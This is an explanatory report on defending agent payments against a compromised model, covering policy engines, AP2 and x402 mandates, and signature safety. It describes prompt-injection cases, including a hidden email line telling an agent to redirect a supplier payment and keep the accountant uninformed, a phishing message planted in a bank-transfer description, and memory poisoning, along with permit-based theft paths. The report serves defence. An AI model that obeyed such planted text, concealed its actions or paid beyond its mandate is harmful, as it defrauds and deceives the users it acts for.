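# Protecting payment authority when an AI agent's model may be compromised

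## How an AI agent makes a payment and how it can be turned against its user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps towards a goal and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents now shop online, settle invoices and move money between accounts. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as software that holds money or a means of payment, plans and executes transactions without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks and other agents. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that 20% of consumers had given an agent access to financial accounts, compared with 36% for email, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

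The two kinds of access are risky together because emails, web pages and invoices contain text written by strangers, which can change what the model does next. One family of defences assumes that this manipulation will happen. The model can propose payments, but separate software decides whether to approve them, using rules that the model cannot change.

### One rent payment, step by step

A tenant tells an agent to pay this month's rent of $1,200. The tenant has already set a policy that allows the agent to pay only the landlord and two utility companies, caps each payment at $1,500, and caps total payments in a calendar month at $2,000.

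The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, keeps its memory and carries out its requests. The harness combines the tenant's request with its own standing instructions, any notes from earlier sessions and a list of available functions, and sends all of this to the model as text. The model has no connection to the bank and can only produce more text. To find out what is due, it produces a request to search the tenant's mailbox. The harness runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the model's input. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here the function is a transfer, and the model fills in the landlord's account number and the amount, $1,200.

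The harness hands the tool call to the policy engine, the component that allows or denies a proposed payment under stated rules. Let *p* be the payee, *a* the amount and *s* the sum that the agent has already paid out this month. The policy engine allows the payment only if

- *p* is on the allowlist, the list of permitted payees;
- *a* ≤ $1,500; and
- *s* + *a* ≤ $2,000.

If the utility bills came to $300 earlier in the month, the rent brings the total to $1,500 and the policy engine allows the payment. A second rent payment in the same month would bring the total to $2,700, so the policy engine would deny it. An allowed payment goes on to the execution point, which may be a bank, a wallet or a payment service. Money leaves the account only at the execution point.

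### The email about the new account

Now an email arrives that appears to come from the landlord. It says the landlord's account has changed and gives a new account number for the rent.

This kind of fraud predates AI agents. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes a company that approves a transfer to an overseas supplier. The supplier and invoice are real and the amount matches the contract, but the bank account number has changed because of an email from the managing director's own address, and nobody phoned to check.

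An agent gives the fraudster another opening, because an email can contain text that only the agent will notice. *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a post on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, describes a hypothetical email from a supplier that looks ordinary but has an extra line in white type on a white background. The line instructs the agent to replace the account number in the supplier's record, prepare the payment to the new number and not tell the accountant.

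Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that steers the model towards actions its user did not ask for. It works because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably treat the first as a command and the second as information. An attacker can plant this text in almost any field that an outsider can fill in. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how two researchers at the security firm Blue41 put instructions in the description line of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a phishing message. No money moved in that demonstration because the attack targeted the customer's trust in the assistant.

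In the rent example, the manipulated model produces a tool call to pay $1,200 into the fraudster's account. The amount passes both limits, so only the payee check can stop the payment. The policy engine denies it if the allowlist holds the landlord's account number, but lets it through if the allowlist holds only the word "landlord" and the account number comes from the agent.

The tenant may notice nothing either way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

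### Why defenders plan for the attack to succeed

Developers have trained and instructed models to ignore planted text, and many have reported excellent results, often from tests against fixed lists of known attacks. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and rewrites the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. One defence reminds the model of the user's request by repeating it after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks beat this defence more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks. One successful attack presented the attacker's steps as a credential check that had to be completed before the user's task.

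Models have become much harder to fool since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 on a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. For agents that work through tool calls, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, in 129 browser scenarios. Given these results, a bank could reasonably ask whether it still needs to plan for attacks that succeed.

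The best reason to do so comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack models in each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attack texts so far. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% at the full budget. None of the other six models resisted in more than 10% at the full budget. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the attacks aimed to trigger harmless, irrelevant tool calls, which a model may refuse less readily than a theft. Even so, the most important result for payments is that three weaker attacking models did not succeed against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario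 within 150 attempts, while a stronger one succeeded in 13%. A perfect score therefore depends partly on the attacker's ability, and attackers keep improving.

Thieves also need few of their attacks to work. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would compromise one agent on average.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification that Google published for purchases by agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires implementers to treat all language models and agents as potential attackers. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar similarly advises corporate security teams to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to contain the damage with controls outside it, but concedes that the best-known attacks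 so far are research demonstrations.

Some evidence also favours putting the check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine arrangements for protecting secrets given to a model. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is easier to search for than a fraudulent payment is to recognise, so a payment check cannot be assumed to do as well. Evidence closer to payments comes from researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, who found that nine of ten leading models bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

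The aim, then, is that a compromised agent may propose anything, yet only permitted payments happen.

### Three levels of compromise

That aim is harder to meet when the attacker controls more. Upstream compromise means the attacker controls something that feeds the policy engine, and it has three levels.

At the level of model output, the attacker controls everything the model writes, including the payee, amount and any explanation in each tool call, and the reassuring message to the tenant afterwards. The harness still works as intended. It passes on the tenant's original request unaltered, and if it keeps the running total *s*, that total is still correct. An injection that exists only in the current session ends when the session does.

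When the attacker controls the harness and its memory, those records are unreliable. The attacker can rewrite the tenant's request before the policy engine sees it, report that the agent has paid nothing this month, send tool calls that no model produced, and use any password or key that the harness holds. The attack can also outlast the session. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every time the agent starts. In the rent example, a saved note with the false account number would redirect next month's rent too, without a second email.

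An attacker who controls the host machine controls everything that runs or is stored on it, including the files, the keys, and the screen on which the tenant reads and approves a payment. If the policy engine runs there, the attacker can raise the $1,500 limit or skip the check. Only checks that run elsewhere, such as at the bank, can still stop an unauthorized payment.

An attack can spread from one level to the next. A manipulated model with permission to save notes can poison the memory without any software flaw. TechRadar reported that Salt Labs researchers emailed disguised JavaScript to Manus, a commercial agent, which ran the code in its own runtime environment while trying to decode the message. Manus warned the user only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed, but a defence designed for an attacker who controls only the model's output would have been inadequate against this attack.

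### Signatures, mandates and single-use numbers

When the harness may be compromised, a policy engine can use digital signatures to verify what the tenant approved. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. Software computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. If someone changes $1,200 to $1,300 in a signed message, the check fails, so a compromised harness can deliver or withhold the message but cannot alter it undetected.

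A signature shows which key signed a text and that the text has not changed since, but not whether the signer understood the text or wanted what it describes. This guarantee holds only while the private key stays secret. If the key is stored in the harness, an attacker who controls the harness can sign anything.

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It could be the tenant's policy or an approval of only this month's rent.

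A signature doesn't prevent an order from being reused, because a copy of a valid signature is also valid. Someone who holds a signed order to pay $1,200 could submit it twice, which is called a replay. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number that the signer includes in the message and never uses again. Whoever checks the orders records each accepted nonce and rejects any order that reuses one.

### AP2

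*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates AP2 v0.1 to 2025 and v0.2 to April 2026. The names of the mandates changed between the two versions. In v0.1, according to Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?*, a user who would be absent signed an Intent Mandate in advance, a user who was present signed a Cart Mandate for the finished basket, and a Payment Mandate accompanied the purchase in both cases. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one finished purchase.

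If the landlord took part in AP2 as a merchant, the rent could go through in the tenant's absence like this:

1. The tenant approves open mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it. Eco, a payments company, lists the limits that an open Payment Mandate can carry, among them allowed payees, an amount range, a budget and a range of dates. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
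2. The landlord's system signs a description of the charge, which AP2 calls the checkout.
3. The agent fills in closed mandates for $1,200 and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if the checkout changes.
4. The credential provider, the party that supplies the means of payment, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the tenant's limits and releases a payment credential. The landlord's system makes the matching check on the Checkout Mandate, and a payment processor then completes the payment.

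A tenant who is present signs the closed mandates directly, so no open mandates are used. Whether or not the tenant is present, AP2 requires the checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if a participant uses a language model for everything else. The credential provider and the merchant thus share the work of the policy engine. Their checks hold the agent to the signed limits, but Aviv and colleagues show that an attacker can still steer the agent towards an unwanted purchase before anyone signs.

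### x402

The other protocol, x402, began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and suits small automatic purchases, such as a single query to a paid database. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. When an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent's wallet signs a payment message, and the agent repeats the request with that message attached. The server can check and collect the payment itself or have a service called a facilitator do both. Circle explains that a facilitator spares sellers from dealing with a blockchain.

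In the basic form of x402, the wallet signs six values, which the specification lists as the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the times at which the authorisation begins and ends, and a random 32-byte nonce. The signature prevents anyone from redirecting the money or changing the amount, and the nonce prevents the payment from being collected twice. None of the six values records what the user asked for or which limits the user set. Fireblocks notes that under the token standard behind this form, a third party submits the signed transfer, so the wallet does not have to send the payment itself. A policy engine that guards such a wallet therefore has to reach its decision before the wallet signs.

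## What payment authority is and how much a signature grants

When the tenant's agent pays the rent, the model proposes the payment, the policy engine authorises it under the tenant's rules and the bank executes it. In practice one component often holds several of these powers. A signed payment message makes them even harder to separate, because anyone who obtains it may be able to execute the payment.

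### Proposing, authorising and executing

The same agent can have different powers in different installations. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on measuring the authority of agents, compares banking systems that contain an agent called the Case Handler. In one system, the Case Handler can pay directly through the bank's payment interface, so an attacker who takes it over can steal money at once. In another, it can only request payments and a separate Payment Reviewer can only approve them, so the attacker must also deceive or control the reviewer. *AuthorityLens* therefore measures authority separately for each configuration.

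Passing on an approval is also different from giving one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) gives the example of a reimbursement, where an agent may forward a claim of approval but has no right to sign the approval or trigger the payment. The agent that pays can see only a message about the approval, which may be false or out of date. If the agent treats that message as the approval, anyone who can send it a message can authorise a payment. The paper's framework instead requires proof from parties entitled to approve, such as any two of three signers, and a verifier checks that proof at the payment tool.

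### The confused deputy

Programmers knew about this kind of mistake long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. The staff therefore let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

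Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to misuse its own authority in this way.

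The obvious repairs did not work well. A rule against writing to the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a rule against writing to the whole directory would block legitimate requests. Tymshare let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify one thing and carry the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

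*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference with two Unix commands. The copy command, `cp`, receives two file names as text, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. When the user redirects the input and output of `cat`, it receives two files that are already open and needs access to nothing else. An agent that holds the tenant's bank password and reads account numbers from emails is like `cp`, while an agent that holds a credential valid only for paying the landlord is like `cat`.

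The email about the landlord's new account is a confused deputy attack. The fraudster has no access to the tenant's money, but the agent does, and the fraudster supplies the account number. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines these attacks and proves that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Capabilities prevent many attacks in which the attacker explicitly names the target, but they can fail when the attacker influences the choice of target indirectly. Suppose the tenant's agent holds one credential for the landlord and another for the electricity company. A planted email that supplies no account number could still persuade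 the agent to use the wrong credential, which would work as designed and send the money to the wrong payee.

Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack, but those conditions are so strict that they make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking provenance, which means keeping a trustworthy record of who supplied a value, gives the same guarantee with fewer restrictions.

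### Frameworks that treat access to a tool as permission

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools and forms part of the harness. A framework can control which tools the model may call, but whether a particular call is acceptable, given its payee and amount, is a separate decision. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether popular frameworks make that decision.

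The audit covered the public source code of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic looked in each for code that checks the actual values in every tool call before the call takes effect. The check had to be deterministic and fail closed, which means denying a payment when the check cannot be completed. All three products limited the available tools by default, but none checked the values in this way.

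LangChain looks up the tool named in the model's output, generally checks that the input has the right format, and then runs the tool. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer restrict which actions are allowed and what the Stripe key can do. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplies. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but it accepts a thief's account number if the format is correct.

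Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the consequence with a LangChain tool for changing a merchant's payout account, connected to a mock payment system. LangChain executed a fixed malicious tool call that named the attacker's account. ScopeGate, a policy engine that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, denied the identical call because the account was not on the merchant's allowlist. ScopeGate also denied all 48 calls in a prepared set of attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls that an adaptive attacker produced over 40 rounds. It denied none of the 10 legitimate calls.

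An earlier version of ScopeGate denied any amount greater than the ceiling. This rule allowed NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic, because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The corrected rule requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a separate audit, *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three met any of the audit's eight requirements for controlling delegated authority, such as making each decision outside the model. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, partly met some of them.

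These researchers have an interest in the result, since Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and Mellafe Zuvic was promoting a new tool. But their main finding is easy to verify in public code. It does not imply that the frameworks are malfunctioning because, as Dantuluri and Sundi point out, none of them claims to be an authorisation system. Developers have to add the check themselves. Stripe's remote servers may also apply checks that Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect.

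### Measuring authority by its effects

A list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for every effect it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. Similarly, an agent that can edit supplier records has some authority over payments if the accounts software pays whatever account numbers are in those records.

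Payment authority is the power to move money out of an account, measured by every transfer its holder could cause. Dantuluri and Sundi measured authority this way for all actions, not just payments, in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who controlled a helper agent could perform all 8,100 when the main agent passed the helper its full credential, but only 1.5 on average when software narrowed the credential to the helper's task. The environment was artificial, but the comparison shows how much more authority a credential can carry than a task requires.

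*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for payments from cryptocurrency wallets. The user approves a purchase in everyday terms, such as a shop and a price. The wallet then signs a message for a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and the contract's code determines what the signature allows. The definition compares what the user approved with everything the signature allows.

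In this model, a mandate *M* specifies

- a blockchain and an asset, such as a particular digital currency;
- a finite set *Y* of payee addresses;
- a maximum total *K*; and
- a start time *t*₀ and an end time *t*₁.

The mandate allows a sequence of transfers with amounts *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ if *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≤ *K* and every transfer uses the right blockchain and asset, goes to an address in *Y* and happens between *t*₀ and *t*₁.

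The authority closure of a signed object *σ*, written Auth(*σ*), is the set of all transfer sequences out of the user's account that an adversary could cause with that object and no other signature from the user. The adversary may control the agent, the merchant and any service that submits payments. It can delay the object, submit it repeatedly or split the amount. Let Allowed(*M*) be the set of all sequences that the mandate allows. The object is safe for that mandate exactly when

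Auth(*σ*) ⊆ Allowed(*M*).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A single forbidden sequence in Auth(*σ*) makes the object unsafe, even if no honest participant would carry it out.

### The coffee subscription

You et al. illustrate the definition with a coffee subscription. A user tells a shopping agent to pay a shop called Bean & Byte at most $25 by Friday, using the digital dollar USDC on the Base blockchain. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that contains the shop's address, an amount of 25 USDC, the correct blockchain, and a Friday deadline. Everything on the screen matches the user's instructions.

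*ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020), the standard that defines permits, specifies that submitting a permit creates an allowance rather than making a payment. An allowance is a standing right for a named spender to move up to a set amount out of the owner's account. The deadline limits when someone can submit the permit, but it has no effect on the allowance once it exists. The spender chooses the recipient of each transfer.

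The theft could happen like this:

1. On Thursday the wallet signs the permit and someone submits it, which gives the shop an allowance of 25 USDC.
2. Friday's deadline passes, but the shop has not yet used the allowance.
3. A month later a thief steals the shop's private key and sends the 25 USDC to the thief's own address.

The total never exceeds 25 USDC, and the shop would have used up the allowance if it had collected promptly. The permit is unsafe because it allows payments to payees and at times that the user did not approve.

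The same permit field can have a different effect in another contract, so reading the permit more carefully would not reveal the problem. Lundfall notes that the permit function of a token called Stake has the same interface as that of the digital currency Dai. In Stake, the expiry time also ends the spender's right to move money.

The draft standard *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026) would make lasting allowances less dangerous by making every allowance expire after a maximum period set by the token's contract. The permit's deadline would still limit only when it could be submitted. With a maximum of one day, a permit submitted late on Friday would create an allowance that lasted until late on Saturday. The spender could still send the money to anyone, so the coffee permit would remain unsafe.

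Thieves already exploit permits signed by people. Scam Sniffer's *2025 crypto phishing losses fall 83% to $84 million* covers thefts through websites that trick visitors into signing harmful messages. The largest of these thefts in 2025, worth $6.5 million, used a permit. Permits and signatures for a related contract called Permit2 accounted for 38% of losses in cases of at least $1 million. The figures show that the method works, but not how often thieves use it against agents, because they include no separate count for agents.

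### What a safe signature must contain

You and colleagues prove a theorem about 13 types of signed object used in agent payments. It applies to mandates with a finite set of payees, a maximum total and an end time, and it assumes that the account holds more than the maximum. An object that gives any direct power to move money can be safe only if it meets three conditions:

- The signed fields, or contract code that the wallet trusts, determine who can receive money.
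- The signed fields limit the total.
- Every possible transfer falls within the mandate's time window.

The proof shows how an attacker would exploit each missing condition. If the recipient is open, the attacker sends money to an address outside *Y*. If the total is open, the attacker repeats or enlarges transfers until their total exceeds *K*, which is possible because the account holds enough. If the timing is open, the attacker makes a transfer before *t*₀ or after *t*₁. Each resulting sequence is in Auth(*σ*) but not in Allowed(*M*), so the object is unsafe.

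The table below applies these conditions to five types of object. Permit2 is a shared contract that moves tokens for users who have given it a standing approval.

| Signed object | Possible recipients | Possible transfer times | Can it be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-2612 permit | Anyone the spender chooses | Any time until the allowance is used or revoked | No |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the allowance expires | No |
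| Permit2 single transfer with no fixed recipient | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the deadline | No |
| Ordinary signed transfer held by the agent | The signed recipient | Any time until someone submits it | No |
| Basic x402 authorisation | The signed recipient | Between the signed start and end times | Yes |

The one exception in the permit row is a permit that names Permit2 itself as the spender. It gives no direct power over money, because Permit2 needs a further signature before it moves any. The basic x402 authorisation qualifies because its six signed values include the recipient, the amount and both times. It is still unsafe if those values conflict with the mandate, for example if the recipient is a thief.

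More elaborate permissions can grant more authority than they appear to. Some wallets let a user delegate limited powers to an agent's account. If the user approved only one payment of $10, a limit of $10 a day is too broad because it allows $70 over a week. A delegation might also name the shop as the only permitted address but let the agent both send money and create allowances. The agent could then give the shop an allowance, which the shop could spend anywhere.

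You et al. also tested a relaxed definition, because a buyer might object that a trusted shop is free to do what it likes with its $25. Under this definition, money counts as paid to the shop if the shop chose where to send it. Some Permit2 objects can then be safe, but ERC-2612 permits still cannot, because their allowances never expire. The stricter definition is better suited to a grant that outlasts the purchase, since a thief might steal the shop's key while the grant is still valid.

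Card payments can follow the same principle. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use payment token for purchases through ChatGPT, restricted to a specific merchant, checkout session and currency, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The theorem does not cover this token because You and colleagues studied only cryptocurrency wallets. The token's safety depends on the merchant's payment provider enforcing the limits.

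### Closure and the other checks

Closure is the checker that You and colleagues built to apply their definition before a wallet signs. It calculates the blockchain and asset, the set *R* of possible recipients, the largest possible total *A*, and the earliest and latest possible transfer times, *f* and *l*. It accepts the object if the blockchain and asset match the mandate and if

*R* ⊆ *Y*, *A* ≤ *K*, *t*₀ ≤ *f* and *l* ≤ *t*₁.

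An object that gives no direct power over money also passes. Closure's rules for each type of object come from the code of the contract that would accept it. When Closure does not recognise the contract, it assumes the recipient could be anyone, so it fails closed. The researchers prove that, if the trusted contracts behave as their code specifies, Closure never underestimates what the 13 types of object can do. Any object Closure accepts is therefore safe under their assumptions.

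To test this, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects, each with its own mandate. Some were correct, and others had faults such as a similar-looking payee address or a deadline that was too late. They then ran 62,979 attack programs on a local copy of a blockchain. A program could submit an object, wait, spend an allowance or try to use the object again. At least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade for 1,680 of the objects, and none did for the other 450.

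The next table shows how many of the 1,680 unsafe objects passed each check.

| Check before signing | Unsafe objects accepted |
|---|---:|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and reject leftover allowances | 630 |
| Compare payee, amount, asset and blockchain | 570 |
| Compare those fields and the expiry time | 295 |
| Check addresses against an allowlist and compare amount, asset and blockchain | 646 |
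| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 safe objects. The address allowlist wrongly rejected 108 of them.

Two conventional checks, a comparison of fields and expiry time and an address allowlist, still missed 265 unsafe objects when combined. These objects varied greatly in seriousness. Ninety were permits or Permit2 objects that displayed correct details but let an attacker take the full amount. Another 30 were pairs of authorisations for one purchase, such as a retry might create, which let the payee collect twice. Of the rest, 90 became valid too early and 55 exceeded the maximum by a tiny amount.

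One of the permits was for 285.09 USDC, exactly the maximum in its mandate. The permit's deadline was 30.8 hours after signing, and the mandate ended 46.4 hours after signing. The conventional checks accepted the permit. The attack program submitted it immediately, then waited until 31.9 days after signing, 30 days after the mandate had ended, to move the full amount to the attacker's address. Closure rejected the permit because it left the recipient and timing of the transfer open.

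Simulation missed this attack because it tests only one sequence in Auth(*σ*). When a wallet simulates submitting a permit, the balance stays the same, but the permit leaves an allowance that the spender can use later. Searching for leftover allowances catches such permits, but it does not catch an authorisation with too late a deadline or an ordinary signed transfer that someone could submit next month. A successful simulation shows that a signed object can produce the intended payment, but it does not rule out other payments.

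A check can also fail because it compares the payment with the wrong source. An x402 facilitator checks a signed payment against the terms supplied by the merchant. You et al. tested a version of this check on 780 unsafe objects. It accepted 120 when the terms came from the user's mandate and 690 when a dishonest merchant wrote them.

The amount on the screen can be misleading too. USDC amounts have six decimal places, and software that assumes 18 makes the amount a trillion times too large. An exact transfer of that amount fails harmlessly because the account lacks the funds, but an allowance of that amount lets the spender take the entire balance.

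Closure's perfect score should be treated with some caution because the same researchers wrote the checker and the library of attacks. In early tests, the library lacked some attacks that Closure's rules covered, such as using a recurring allowance in every period, and the researchers added them. They also used a testing tool that assembled its own attack sequences. It found forbidden transfers for 49 of 56 unsafe objects and for none of the objects Closure had accepted. For the seven it missed, the transfers required precise timing, an exact amount or a particular sequence of steps, so it could have missed a similar flaw in an accepted object.

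The proof is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the contracts Closure trusts behave as expected, that ordinary transfers sent by the wallet take effect immediately, and that the account has no other risky permissions outstanding. The researchers generated the objects themselves, so the results do not measure how common unsafe signatures are in practice.

Closure worked as intended in two local checkouts with the standard x402 software. Payments of 25 USDC to the approved shop went through, and Closure refused requests to pay someone else. In one checkout it also refused to pay the approved shop 26 USDC, although the software's own limit was 40 USDC.

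Closure's protection depends on a correct mandate. Before Closure can check the coffee purchase, other software has to translate "Bean & Byte" into a blockchain address and $25 into an amount of a specific token. If that software lists a thief's address under the shop's name, Closure will accept a payment to the thief. If the harness supplied the mandate, an attacker who controlled the harness could do the same, so You and colleagues have the wallet create and store the mandate on the user's behalf.

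## Separating the policy engine from the model

Closure keeps its mandate in the wallet because a compromised harness could supply a false one. The same concern applies to every policy engine, because its rules don't protect payments if an attacker can rewrite them or make a payment without the engine checking it.

### The reference monitor

Security researchers worked out what such a check needs long before AI agents existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource such as a file. It has three requirements:

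- It is tamper-proof.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

A policy engine that the agent can reconfigure is not tamper-proof, because a manipulated agent could add the fraudster's account to the allowlist. If the agent can also pay the rent through a browser logged in to the tenant's bank, payments do not always go through the policy engine. A language model that judges whether each payment looks legitimate is too complex to verify, because nobody can test its response to every email a fraudster might write.

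In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still use. One is least privilege, which means giving each component only the powers it needs. The agent needs to propose a rent payment, but it does not need the bank password. Another is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that this makes the design easier to test and validate. A policy engine that also summarised invoices would contain more code that could fail and would read more text that a fraudster could write.

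*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and applies these principles to agents. It argues that a system should authorise each tool call when it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued when the agent starts. It acknowledges that none of the principles is new, but agents make them harder to apply because the user who wants the payment, the model that chooses it, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

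### Five places to put the check

The simplest option is to put the policy in the prompt by telling the model to pay only the landlord and the two utility companies. But the harness still holds the credential and carries out any tool call the model produces, even one that breaks this instruction. Amazon Web Services warns developers in *agents-pay*, its package of instructions and scripts for letting agents pay for web content, that "an instruction to a model is not an access control".

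A check in the harness is ordinary code that runs between the tool call and the payment. In the agents-pay package, for example, a script loads a policy file and checks the recipient, amount, digital currency and blockchain before it requests a signature. Nothing the model writes can change the result, but AWS concedes that a process with the agent's cloud credentials and unrestricted command-line access can skip the script or edit the files it relies on.

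A separate service runs under its own account, preferably on its own machine, and holds the payment credential. The harness can only send it proposals. The service must also keep its own record of past payments, because it cannot rely on the harness's record.

The wallet or payment network can enforce limits too. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business define what its agents may buy and enforces spending limits at the point of payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet instead asks the user to confirm the items, amount and card for every purchase, for example with a fingerprint. The agent never sees the real card number, as the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* explains.

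Dedicated hardware keeps the signing key in a protected chip or in an enclave, a region of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Some hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, so a bank can check which code controls the key. The payment rules must also run inside the hardware, because if it signs anything the host sends, an attacker who controls the host can empty the account without learning the key.

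The table shows whether each placement still enforces the policy at the three levels of compromise, assuming that the policy is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

| Placement | Who holds the credential | Attacker controls model output | Attacker controls harness and memory | Attacker controls the agent's host | Typical bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Harness | No | No | No | Planted text persuades the model |
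| Check in the harness | Harness | Yes, if the model cannot run arbitrary code or edit the policy | No | No | Code calls the bank directly |
| Separate service | The service | Yes | Yes | Only if the service runs on another machine | Someone steals an administrator's login |
| Wallet or payment network | Wallet provider, card issuer or bank | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user sets limits and approves payments on another device | The agent uses an account without limits |
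| Dedicated hardware | The device | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules and the payment record are protected by the device | The device signs whatever the host sends |

Suppose a fraudster emails the agent, claiming that the landlord has a new bank account. If the only safeguard is a rule in the prompt, the email may convince the model that the account is the landlord's, and the agent then sends the fraudster $1,200. A check in the harness denies that payment because the new account number is not on the allowlist. However, an attacker who takes over the harness can use the bank credential directly and take the whole balance.

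A separate service would deny the payment even if the harness were compromised. The attacker could still make the service pay the landlord and the utility companies up to $1,700 more this month, because the policy allows it. That would inconvenience the tenant, but the fraudster would receive nothing.

If the service runs on the tenant's laptop beside the agent, an attacker who controls the laptop can take the service's credential too. A limit at the bank would still work unless the tenant manages the bank's allowlist on the same laptop. In that case, the attacker could display the landlord's name above the fraudster's account number. Approving allowlist changes on a separate phone avoids that problem.

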